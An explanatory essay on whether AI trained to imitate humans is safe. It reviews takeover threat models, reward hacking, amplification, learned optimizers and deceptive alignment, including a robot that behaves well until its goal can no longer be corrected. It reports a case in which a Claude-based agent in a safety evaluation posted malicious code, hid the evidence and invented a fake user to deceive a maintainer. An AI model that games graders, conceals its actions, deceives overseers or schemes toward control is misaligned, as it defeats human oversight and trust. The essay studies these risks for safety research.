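# The objection that an AI trained to imitate humans will be safe

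## The case that imitating humans makes an AI safe

In imitation learning, engineers train a model to give the output that a human would have given in the same context. The resulting model is called an imitation learner, or imitator. The first stage of building a chatbot uses this method, training the model to continue text that people wrote. One of the most common replies to the fear that advanced AI will escape human control is that an AI trained to imitate humans will be safe.

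Researchers who hold that fear often speak of an "AI takeover". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports a lecture in which Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots, defined the term as a situation where AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. In his description, even a president who wanted to stop them would do no better than a private citizen taking on the US military. The usual account of how this could happen starts with a system that searches for whatever action best serves some goal. Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so a strong enough search may settle on acquiring all of them.

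The objection is that developers could avoid building a dangerous AI by training it to do what a person would do. People lie, cheat and start wars, but no person has ever taken control of all humanity, and hardly anybody wants the species to die out. A faithful copy of human behaviour ought to have the same record. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend this view in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, where they review the published arguments that imitators threaten human extinction and reject every one.

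### How imitation training works

Training requires many examples, each pairing a context with the action a human took in it. The model is usually a neural network, which Cohen and Hutter describe as a program that depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A small change in the parameters makes a small change in the program. Given a context, the network outputs a probability for each possible action. For each example, the training procedure works out how each parameter would have to change to make the human's action more likely, then moves it slightly in that direction. After training, the network can predict human actions in contexts that were not in the training examples.

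Imitation training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. People also have policies in this statistical sense, and the aim of training is to bring the model's policy close to theirs. For a language model, the situation is a stretch of text and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, is mostly next-token prediction on human text, in which the model is trained to assign high probability to the token that came next.

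"Close" needs a measure, and the usual one is the KL divergence. Suppose that after the words "Would you like some", people write "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half, while a badly trained model gives "tea" 99% and "coffee" 1%. For each recorded word, training charges the model a penalty equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that word. "Tea" costs about 0.01 bits and "coffee" 6.64 bits, for an average of 3.33. A perfect copy would pay 1 bit on average, since nothing predicts a fair coin better than even odds. The excess of 2.33 bits is the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's:

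D(human ‖ model) = Σ human(a) × log₂ [ human(a) / model(a) ], summed over all actions a.

The order matters. If the model comes first, the same two distributions give 0.92 bits.

The two directions also penalize different errors. The human-first divergence is large when a model treats something people often do as nearly impossible, but it rises very little when the model occasionally does something people never do. If a model gives "tea" and "coffee" 49.5% each and puts the last 1% on a word no human would write there, the human-first divergence is only 0.015 bits, while the model-first divergence is infinite. Ordinary imitation training lowers the human-first version, which is less reassuring for safety because a model can score almost perfectly and still do something inhuman one time in a hundred. More data and better models reduce that rate, but training discourages such errors only weakly.

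### Pure imitators and today's leading models

Today's leading models are not pure imitators, because their developers apply reinforcement learning after pretraining. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they earn a high score, whether or not a human would have taken them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped invent, the score comes from people's ratings of the model's answers. Other scores come from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. In November 2026, Christiano argued that AI companies should pause work on their algorithms until they can protect them from theft, and he named both pretraining and reinforcement learning (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

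Cohen and Hutter make the same distinction. They worry about reinforcement learners and other long-term planners, which developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They want regulators to restrict those systems but not imitators.

Christiano, too, is alarmed about the stage of training that uses scores. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton organises, and said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, paraphrases the two men as saying that training gives the AI an incentive to get a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, it posted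 malicious code to complete a challenge, then hid the evidence and created a fake user to persuade the human maintainer that its request was reasonable. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, he said in an interview the same month that he expected better graders and fixes for "reward hacks" (ways of scoring well without doing the task) to help for the next few generations of models.

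People have long used fake accounts to vouch for themselves, and an imitator that had read about this trick could copy it. So the incident doesn't clearly show a difference between the two kinds of training. It does show why the newcomer's reply gives little reassurance about current products. Reward training reinforces whatever tactics get the task marked as done, whether or not a person would have been willing to use them, unless developers add a term for that to the reward, which is a separate design. For the same reason, misbehaviour in a reward-trained model is weak evidence against pure imitators.

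### Running many copies of a household

Imitation is appealing because a system that predicts its user's action and takes it "never does anything you wouldn't do", as Christiano grants in *Against mimicry*, an essay that ultimately rejects the idea. The system will not plan to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place, and the reason is simple enough for anyone to check.

Christiano also answers some early objections. One is that no human is ever in an AI's situation. He suggests imagining the user operating the machine by remote control, so that the user's outputs have the same format as the machine's. The user will know things that the machine cannot observe, but the machine can still predict the user's action from its own sensor readings. Another objection is that prediction seems a roundabout way to solve a problem. He replies that if the user is making a plan, a planning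 algorithm may be a good tool for predicting it.

Cohen (2019) turned this into a proposal in *Just Imitate Humans?* A group of people in a house with a computer would respond at the keyboard to images, videos and audio files. Their keystrokes would count as the actions, and everything that reaches them between keystrokes as the observation. The learner would then learn the policy of the group as a whole. In the idealised version, with unlimited computing power, it starts from a set of candidate policies that includes the true one, picks the most probable candidate given the recordings, and freezes it once the operators are satisfied. A practical version would have to approximate this. Cohen adds that the people can be happy ones who earnestly try to follow instructions.

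A single copy of a household would not be much use, but Cohen hoped that a very large number of copies, thinking much faster than people do, might be able to police the world against dangerous AI. The proposal thus answers the obvious objection that a human-level system cannot protect anyone from a superhuman one. Whether such a large group of copies would still be as safe as the people in the house is a separate dispute.

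A commenter on the post objected that the copies would arrive too late. A safe imitation has to be accurate, down to irrelevant quirks and slips, and that takes a great deal of data about people. A dangerous goal-seeking system can model people coarsely, capturing only the details that serve its goal. Cohen replied that the two tasks looked about equally hard, because a goal-seeking system must model the world, which contains people, and an imitator must model people, who carry a model of the world in their heads. He conceded the point for chess and driving. But he thought that to take over the world, a system would need to understand how people reason strategically and how to fool them, which is the hard part of modeling a person.

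Half of this has held up since 2019. The most general AI systems came from imitation, through pretraining on human text, rather than from training systems from scratch to seek goals. The other half depended on convincing every serious laboratory to stop at imitation, which Cohen listed as an open challenge, and the leading laboratories went on to add reinforcement learning.

Wyeth's *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* later tied imitation to the wider problem of alignment, the task of getting an AI to pursue what people want. Wyeth argues that any aligned AI must represent a person in enough detail to capture that person's values, and must also care about those values. The second requirement is hard to get exactly right. A faithful model of the person does not have to meet it separately, because when the model runs, it already pursues the person's values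 as the person would. Wyeth acknowledges that the model must keep acting like the person in new circumstances and over long runs, which takes hard engineering and theory.

Cohen and Hutter give the most rigorous version of the argument. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a human on both counts. But an advanced imitator is by definition good at imitating, so the better the training works, the less likely this catastrophe becomes. For a system that maximises a score, by contrast, more competence tends to mean more danger. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who claims imitation training could end in extinction must carefully establish every step by which it would happen. Most such accounts involve some inner part of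 the imitator taking control of the whole, which is part of the question of whether an imitator could acquire goals of its own.

### No human ever had the chance

Matthew Barnett attacked the first premise in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 April 2024, responding to a post by Vasco Grilo (2024) of excerpts from Cohen and Hutter's preprint. Barnett agreed that imitators are probably safe but thought the argument for it was weak. He wrote that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has ever been able to, so there is "zero data" on what a person would do with that ability. He thought some people would plainly choose to rule the rest if they could.

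Grilo answered the next day that few people pursue the means to such control, because each extra dollar matters less than the one before. A random person given 10 million dollars, he argued, will put it into index funds and feel no great urge to gamble it on reaching 10 trillion. People also tend to gain power gradually, so a good imitator would avoid a sudden leap. Many imitators would exist at once and keep one another in check. He added that people want power largely because they want praise, and human extinction would leave no one to praise them.

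Barnett accepted the argument from diminishing returns and agreed that imitators would therefore avoid very large risks. But he did not accept that the human record shows restraint, arguing that people gain power slowly because they cannot gain it quickly. He guessed that many people would take 10 trillion dollars without broad consent if they could really keep and spend it, and said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% would. He himself thinks imitators are safe because they will not be powerful enough to do much harm, but he does not regard weakness as a sound basis for safety in the long run.

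Barnett is right on the narrow point. We can't infer what a copy of a person would do with new powers from what no one has done, and a takeover is a situation that appears nowhere in the data. There is historical evidence about people with unusual power over a single country, and much of it is discouraging. The argument is stronger against extinction than against tyranny, because Cohen and Hutter's second premise, about extinction, holds up better. Barnett himself is "pretty confident" that most people would not want everyone dead, and only insists that this is an extrapolation.

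If one person in ten would seize vast wealth given the chance, a thousand imitators, each copying a different person drawn at random, would include about a hundred that would do the same. Geoffrey Miller, in the same comment thread, raised the extreme case of developers who copy people that want human extinction. Cohen's house of contented, cooperative people partly answers both worries, because its designer chooses whom to copy. Developers who pretrain a model on text from the whole internet make no such choice, or a much cruder one.

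### The robot that learns to fail

Christiano's objection in *Against mimicry* concerns what happens when the machine cannot do what the human does, rather than the human's motives. For example, a person might be training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot takes 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over in nearly the same way as the human. Its best imitation may therefore be to knock the pile over.

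The sensible answer is to stack slowly. Consider two robots, one that stacks slowly and fails as often as the human does, and one that fails every time:

| | Stacks in 3 seconds | Stacks in 10 seconds | Pile collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Slow stacker | 0% | 95% | 5% |
| Constant failure | 0% | 0% | 100% |

When the robot's distribution comes first in the KL divergence, the slow stacker's divergence is infinite, because it puts 95% of its probability on something the human never does. The robot that always fails does only what the human sometimes does, and its divergence is log₂(1/0.05), or 4.32 bits. Any chance of a slow stack, however small, makes the divergence infinite, so constant failure is the unique best imitation. Even if the human stacked slowly once in a million trials, the best robot would do so only about once in fifty thousand.

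Ordinary training uses the divergence with the human first. The human usually stacks in 3 seconds and neither robot ever does, so both divergences are infinite and the measure cannot rank them. If each robot instead managed a fast stack by luck once in a thousand trials, with that probability taken from its most common outcome, the slow stacker would score 9.40 bits and the constant failure 9.18. The constant failure would again count as closer to the human, though narrowly. The human never makes a slow stack, so probability on slow stacks does not lower the divergence, while probability on collapses lowers it a little.

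Other measures do no better. A judge who watches one trial and guesses whether the human or the robot performed it will be right 97.5% of the time against either robot, so that test gives no reason to prefer the useful one. A measure that ignores time and records only whether the blocks end up stacked avoids the problem, since the slow stacker then matches the human perfectly. But somebody has to decide that success matters and time does not, and that decision comes from a judgement about what the task is for, not from the human's behaviour. Christiano saw no easy and principled way around this.

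Cohen addressed the example in the discussion of his 2019 post. He argued that good sequence prediction already has the right objective, which is to minimise the KL divergence from the human policy to the imitator's. An imitator that has too little data, or that approximates ideal prediction poorly, may well fail as the robot does, but it will still learn all the human abilities it can. In his view, people who complain that it should simply solve the task are wishing for a more capable kind of safe AI, and he would welcome one if someone could show that it was safe.

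The reply works for the robot arm, whose failures are useless and harmless. The physical version of the problem doesn't arise in Cohen's household, because a computer can produce any keystroke a person can. But a model may still lack a mental ability that people have. Suppose that people always answer a certain kind of sum correctly with a three-digit number, and that a model cannot do the sum at all. If the divergence is measured with the human distribution first, the model's best policy is to spread its probability evenly over the 900 possible answers and state one of them. Shifting half of that probability to "I don't know" would raise the divergence by one bit, because the people in the data never write that. So the imitator gives a wrong answer as if it knew the right one. Admitting ignorance is like the slow stack, in that the user would want it but no human in the data ever does it.

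Once the copy is inexact, the argument loses its simplest appeal, the guarantee that the system "never does anything you wouldn't do". Safety then depends on how the system approximates a target it cannot reach. The response that Christiano called sensible, and the only one he thought researchers really understood, was to go back to maximising something, such as a rater's score for how well the machine's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closely related to that suggestion, and it relies on the scores that he and Hinton now say AI systems learn to game.

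## Does imitating humans keep an AI at human level?

Christiano's robot does worse than the person it copies. An imitator that did better would matter more for safety, since some people, including Matthew Barnett, trust imitators because they expect them to be too weak to do much harm. That expectation comes from the natural assumption that a copy can't be more capable than the original.

### Predicting a person and being one

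Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could cause human extinction, argued against that idea in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). GPTs are OpenAI's family of language models. He supposes that the internet contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, then the two primes. A person can easily write a line by picking two primes, say 83 and 97, multiplying them and putting the answer, 8,051, in front. But a model reading from left to right is given 8,051 first and has to find its factors to predict the rest. With large primes, that is far harder than multiplying, and Yudkowsky did not expect GPTs to manage it.

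Training still rewards factoring. Suppose an author picks two of the 21 two-digit primes at random and writes their product, followed by the primes. A model that can't infer anything about the primes from the product has to spread its probability over all 21, so its penalty for the first prime is 4.39 bits. A model that can factor the product only has to guess which of the two primes comes first, so its penalty is 1 bit. Training therefore pushes the model towards a skill that the author never used, since the author knew the primes before writing the product.

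A lot of writing has hidden causes like this. Yudkowsky mentions the results sections of scientific papers and news reports of events that nobody could have foreseen. He also imagines an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes he will make and act them out on stage. She doesn't have to be error-prone herself. An imitator could likewise be much more capable than its output shows.

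As long as a model reproduces what people write, however, it uses its extra ability to imitate them more accurately, and its behaviour stays as limited as theirs. Cohen and Hutter's safety argument is about behaviour, so hidden ability alone doesn't refute it. Something, such as a change in how developers run the model, further training, or a part of the model with its own goals, would have to put that ability to another use.

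Yudkowsky went further and called it "naked mathematical truth" that a GPT's training task is harder than being a human. Several commenters agreed that a model can keep improving at the training task past human level, but they rejected his comparison. They pointed out that being a human has no upper limit either, since people also face tasks that nobody does perfectly. One suggested the milder reading that perfect prediction is harder than predicting as well as humans do, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this. Perfect performance is also harder than human-level performance at nearly any other task, including chess and computing digits of pi.

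On the milder reading, the argument removes a supposed limit at human level, but it can't be used to predict how capable any particular model will become. Similarly, playing chess perfectly is beyond every human, but many chess programs still play badly.

Yudkowsky also concluded that it would be surprising if GPTs came to think the way humans do. This doesn't follow from the difficulty of the task, because knowing what a system was trained to predict doesn't settle whether its thinking is human or alien. The blogger Scott Alexander draws comparisons with people in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, yet someone doing a sum is not thinking about children. Many neuroscientists believe that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, but people don't notice themselves doing this. When researchers at Anthropic looked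 at how Claude predicts the end of a line of text, they found that it tracks its position in the line along a helix in a six-dimensional space. Alexander points to similarly strange geometry in the brain cells that keep track of location.

### Imitators that beat the people they copied

In some experiments, imitators have produced better output than any of their sources. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes small language models trained on records of human chess games to predict the text of each game one character at a time. The models were given no board, no list of rules and no reward for good moves. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third from players rated up to 1500. Against the chess program Stockfish, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500. The 1500 model did not surpass its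 sources.

The improvement depended on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, a model picks each move with the probability it has learned. At temperatures near zero, it almost always picks the move with the highest probability. The models beat the players only at these low temperatures.

Suppose ten players each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make a blunder, a different one for each player. In their combined games, the best move appears 40% of the time and each blunder 6%. A model that copies this mixture exactly plays no better than the players. A low-temperature model that always chooses the most common move finds the best move every time, because it in effect takes a vote among the players. But if all ten players make the same blunder, that blunder appears 60% of the time, and the low-temperature model always makes it.

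Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the stronger group, which may explain why the model capped at 1500 gained nothing. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in this way.

Every move in the ten-player example is one that people often play. Yet a player who finds the best move 40% of the time would find forty best moves in a row about once in eight million billion games, and the low-temperature model does it every game. So even without reinforcement learning, a model can combine ordinary human actions into behaviour that no human would produce. This is harmless in chess. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

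Averaging is only one way an imitator can outperform the people it imitates. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds skill selection and skill generalization. Selection works because people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is always right about law and always wrong about medicine, a doctor is the reverse, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field. On questions split evenly between the two fields, each is right half the time. A model that perfectly imitates their combined text is right 90% of the time in both fields, even at temperature 1.

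To test these mechanisms, Abreu and colleagues invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. When each expert got only 20% of the facts right but made independent errors, a model trained on 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. In the selection test, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, and with enough experts the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

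Generalization was harder and required the model to combine facts that no single expert knew together. For example, one expert might know where a person was born, and another might know who founded that town. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, against 20% for a method using simple statistical shortcuts. Letting it write out the intermediate step raised the figure to over 60%.

An imitator can therefore be broader and more reliable than anyone it learned from, and everyday language models contain more knowledge than any one person has. These experiments don't show an imitator discovering something that all its sources together lacked. Abreu and colleagues call such a result "skill discovery" and leave it for future work.

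### Byrnes's dilemma

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that imitation can go much beyond this. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he argues that there are only two practical ways for an AI to do impressive things. It can imitate skilled humans, or it can search for actions that achieve an objective, which he calls consequentialism. He agrees that imitators are not ruthless by default, because the people they copy are not. But a system that searches for ways to satisfy an objective tends to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", unless its designers find a way to prevent this.

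Byrnes doesn't expect the safety of imitation to extend to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. If language models keep drawing their ability from imitation, Byrnes expects them never to get far past the human data, so developers will reach superintelligence with some other kind of AI. If developers do get language models that far, in this view, they will have done it by making the models pursue outcomes, which removes the safety that imitation provided. Byrnes thus accepts much of the case for imitators but expects other systems to overtake them.

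Byrnes explains the supposed limit with a thought experiment. Someone seals millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opens it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a comparable position invented language, science and industry with no outside help. Byrnes thinks today's kind of language model could not do anything similar. New fields of knowledge would not fit in a model's context window, so the models would have to keep changing their own parameters. They would then need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would pile up. If they kept ideas that produced good results, then over the centuries those results would shape them more and the original human text less.

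Commenters replied that a good imitator of humans would invent things too, because humans do. On this view, if language models in the box fall short of people in the box, they are poor imitations, and the remedy is to imitate people better. Byrnes answered that models are good at copying "Joe today" and Joe after a month of studying some branch of mathematics, but not at copying how Joe changes during the month. A model that read the diaries of a thousand students would pick up the subject and the usual misunderstandings, but he doubts that it would pick up a general process of learning that it could use to found a field nobody had thought of.

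The commenters are right that an exact imitation of a person would, by definition, learn as the person does. Byrnes's argument is about what training can achieve, and he has a point about the data. The internet contains a vast number of finished textbooks but far fewer detailed records of someone taking years to understand something. Better records and longer training examples might narrow this gap, and Byrnes does not prove that they couldn't.

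The commenters also questioned whether pursuing outcomes requires ruthlessness. Human inventors pursue outcomes, but social instincts restrain most of them, and a model might copy the restraint along with the ambition. One commenter thought there was a better than even chance that repeated training in good character would keep a continually learning AI decent. Byrnes worries that any objective strong enough to keep the learning on track will eventually override the character training. The human example gives some support to both sides, since people learn in line with their existing values but also change those values when doing so brings them success.

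### Proofs that no human had found

Since February, AI has gone well beyond what humans had achieved in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in geometry.

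These results show that systems built on human text can do more than repeat it, though the results still draw heavily on human work. Alpöge, in an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz 2026), says the proof descends from an argument by the mathematician Stepanov. He says he steered the work towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. OpenAI gave two proofs of its December result, and one uses mathematical objects that Kim Morrison defined with two colleagues. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted to see the programme succeed.

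Byrnes could reply that none of this resembles the sealed box, where the models must build new fields on top of other new fields without human input. The box would also work best in mathematics, because a proof checker rejects errors however plausible they look, so mistakes need not pile up. Engineers testing a bridge design, let alone officials testing a policy, have nothing so quick and reliable. Williams says the ability behind the Riemann proof might not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding.

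What the proofs imply about imitation depends on how the companies trained the models, and little about that is public. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised the share of relevant points known to obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The model OpenAI used for Navier–Stokes was also unreleased. Both companies may well have used reinforcement learning, since it suits proofs that can be checked automatically. Yudkowsky inferred that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI good at "anything you can definitely test", but he was judging from outside Anthropic.

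Byrnes holds that language models get nearly all of their ability from pretraining, and he cites several papers that play down what reinforcement learning adds. A commenter objected that developers were using more and more reinforcement learning, so older papers might no longer apply. If Byrnes is right about pretraining, the new theorems came mostly from imitation, and the limit he places on imitation looks too low. If the models could not have proved them without reinforcement learning, the limit may stand, but the models have already moved towards the outcome-driven training that he considers dangerous. A fair test would give a model with only pretraining the same problems and as much computing time. The proofs show that AI can surpass humans in mathematics, but until someone runs this test, we won't know whether a pure imitator can do so.

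### Building something stronger out of imitators

Even if each imitator stayed at human level, a developer could combine them into something much stronger. This is called amplification, and its simplest form is running many copies. OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). That is 880,000 hours, or about a century of uninterrupted work, in less than four days. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, those agents were not pure imitators, but the working hours of a mathematician's copies would add up in the same way.

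Making more copies creates a group with powers that no individual has had, though it does not change how any one copy responds to a given situation. The nearest human comparisons are companies, armies and states. None of them has taken control of everyone, but their members disagree, and some resign or talk to journalists. Copies of one person have the same weaknesses, so an argument that persuades one may persuade them all. This weakens Grilo's hope that many imitators would keep one another in check, unless they are copies of different people.

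Choosing among the work of many copies can also make the group pursue a score, even if every copy imitates humans faithfully. Suppose each copy tries something reckless once in 10,000 attempts. If 10,000 copies each make one attempt, there is a 63% chance that at least one will be reckless. If recklessness raises the score and the developer picks the highest-scoring attempt, the chosen attempt will usually be a reckless one.

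Developers can also run the copies faster. At a hundred times human speed, a copy does nearly two years of thinking in a week. No one has lived those two years in the copy's circumstances, so the model has to predict how the person would have changed, and small errors have more time to build up. The copy is also harder to supervise, because someone reading at the speed the original person thinks would need nearly two years to check a week's work. Cohen's 2019 plan to have copies of a household police the world relied on numbers and speed, so it faces both problems.

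The most ambitious form of amplification, which Christiano has long championed, uses imitators to help train their successors:

1. A person answers questions alone, and developers train an imitator on the answers.
2. The person tackles harder questions by splitting them into parts, giving the parts to many copies of the imitator and assembling the results.
3. Developers train a new imitator on the answers of this whole team, so that one model can do in a single step what the team did together.
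4. The person gets copies of the new imitator as assistants, and the cycle repeats.

If this works, ability grows each round while a human stays in charge of the team, but it may not work. In the discussion of his post, Byrnes imagined capable adults from a century before linear algebra trying to develop it in turn, each with one hour to make progress and write notes for the next. He thinks they would never invent it, because nobody can absorb so many connected new ideas in an hour, however good the notes are. Amplification doesn't require such short shifts, but it requires people to be able to split hard problems into parts that an assistant can handle without understanding the whole.

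Safety is most at risk when developers train the new imitator on the team. Until then, every model is a copy of a human, and Cohen and Hutter's argument applies to each one. The new imitator copies a person with a thousand assistants, and there is no historical record of how such a team behaves. If the first imitator has a slight tendency to hide its mistakes, and the person misses some of those mistakes, the next imitator learns them as correct answers. The person then relies on the work of that imitator's copies in the following round.

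Developers could guard against this by testing each round's answers and keeping only the good ones, but the test would have to catch errors the person cannot see. Developers would also be selecting for whatever passes the test, and Byrnes expects this kind of selection to make the models in his box drift away from their humanlike starting point.

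## Could an imitator acquire its own goals or fail in new situations?

A system trained only to imitate people accurately may behave like a person but work quite differently inside. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, an answer on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that an AI does not become drunk by imitating a drunk person. An AI could likewise imitate kindness without being kind. They expect AIs built with current methods to end up with values unlike ours.

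The comparison also applies in reverse, since an AI that writes a murderer's lines doesn't necessarily want to kill anyone. Like hidden ability, the difference between acting kind and being kind is a problem for Cohen and Hutter's argument only if it might change the AI's behaviour. That could happen if the AI has a goal of its own, or if it encounters a situation where it no longer imitates humans accurately.

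### Learned optimizers

A learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a trained model, or part of one, that itself searches for actions serving some goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with a bottle cap, which keeps water in but does no searching, because its designer did that. Evolution, by contrast, produced human brains, which do search, and often for things other than reproduction.

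Training could produce an unintended goal in the same way. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an AI rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and it scores equally well with either goal until it enters a maze with blue doors.

They also give a reason to expect learned optimizers in models that face very varied tasks. Suppose training has a fixed budget of effort, P, and the model will meet N kinds of situation that each call for different behaviour. Training can spend the budget on ready-made responses, which it has to divide among all N. Or it can build a search routine of strength x, which costs f(x) but helps everywhere. Each situation then gets

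(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², the best choice of x is N/2. With 10 kinds of situation, the search routine raises the total for each one only from 100 to 102.5, but with 40 it raises the total from 25 to 35. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, though human text does cover a huge range of situations. It also records people pursuing goals, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people might require something like human judgement inside the model, "complete with internal motives".

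Cohen accepts much of this. He has argued that people are weak, cautious and lazy optimizers, so a good imitator should be one too. The dispute is over whether an imitator's planning would stay that way.

### Human planning without its limits

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that an AI trained to imitate humans might not be safe. A flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn that people plan, but it probably won't copy how they plan exactly. People look only so far ahead and want only so much. The model might learn a version of human planning without those limits, which would give it reasons to gather money and power. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered and thought small mistakes in the copy might be harmless.

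Suppose the training data describe a shopkeeper who works hard to raise her profits. "She maximises profit" is a simpler description of her than "she tries to raise profits, but closes at six, obeys the law and is content with a comfortable living".

Cohen and Hutter would reply that the simpler description is false, and that the model can detect this. For example, a shopkeeper who cared only about profit would not close at six. An AI capable enough to take over the world to achieve a goal should also be capable of detecting that people don't act that way. It is also unlikely to conclude that people plan like humans in most contexts and like unlimited optimizers in a few, since that is more complicated than treating them as human in every context.

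The penalty used in training shows roughly how quickly evidence can outweigh simplicity. Suppose the false description is 500 bits shorter than the true one, but gives each of the shopkeeper's decisions half the probability that the true one does. It then loses one bit of its advantage per decision. After 500 decisions the two descriptions are equally likely, and after 600 the odds against the false one are about 10³⁰ to one.

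When Cohen put a similar argument to him, Krueger called it very good but wasn't sure it was decisive. A neural network doesn't weigh every possible description at once. He pictured it learning through a series of "aha" moments, in which it might first learn to plan and only later learn to plan as a human does, with human shortcuts and restrictions. The period between the two would be dangerous.

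But that period would fall during pretraining, when nobody acts on the network's predictions. A half-trained planner could do harm only if developers used it too early or if it could prevent training from correcting it.

### A planner inside the imitator

Yudkowsky's argument applies even if the model understands people correctly. In a January 2023 post, he wrote that anything able to simulate a human doing means-end reasoning (working out which actions will achieve a goal) must contain the ability to do such reasoning. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument, this inner reasoner will then discover that controlling humanity is the best way to achieve its ends, and will take control.

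They answer that human means-end reasoning is "a bit lazy", and that an imitator doesn't need the ruthless kind. They also see a more basic mistake in the argument. A planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. Suppose an imitator is predicting someone who wants to get computers manufactured and can send emails and use a bank account. The routine works out which emails that person would send, but this only puts values into a computer's memory and doesn't send the emails. To pursue ends of its own, the routine would have to treat those values as its actions and plan what they could bring about in the world. The person being imitated never faced that problem, so imitation gives the routine no reason to solve it.

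Developers now routinely connect models to email accounts, so the emails may actually be sent. Even then, a pure imitator would be carrying out the plan that the person would have made. The reply is less reassuring if training continues. Hubinger and colleagues note that a system able to reason about optimizers can probably use the same machinery to optimize, and if a developer starts rewarding results, training favors that use.

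### Behaving well until training ends

Deceptive alignment is the hypothesised case of a model that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue another goal later. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with a robot on a three-by-three grid. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five trips, and the developers can change its goal only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first trip, they change its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two trips, it can go to B on the remaining three.

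This strategy makes sense only if the model has a goal that extends beyond the next change to its parameters, knows roughly what training selects for, and expects the threat of being changed to end.

Cohen and Hutter point out that Hubinger and colleagues drew their examples from reinforcement learning, and they doubt that the argument carries over to imitators. Training would produce a scheming component only if it helped to predict human actions. To help with prediction, the component needs to understand the computation it belongs to, but it doesn't need to believe that it is part of a machine on Earth whose outputs will one day affect the world. It has never observed such an effect, so this belief would add unnecessary complexity.

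Even with the belief, the schemer would be unlikely to survive training. To pass as human, the model must contain a component that works out what a human would do, and the schemer only approves the answer. Cohen and Hutter argue that this approval doesn't improve predictions, so training should gradually convert the schemer's parameters to something that does. They compare this to a network trained to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists on audio recordings. If training continues with pictures alone, the network gets worse at recognising the artists.

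Cohen and Hutter admit that this is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on the model's architecture, meaning how its parts connect. If the same parameters do the scheming and the imitating, training cannot simply wear away the scheming and keep the imitation. They think a more careful version of the argument still works, but they trust it less than arguments that hold for any architecture. The case where the parameters overlap also matters most. Hubinger and colleagues had warned readers not to picture a learned optimizer as a separate agent inside the network, since in their account the whole network does the optimizing.

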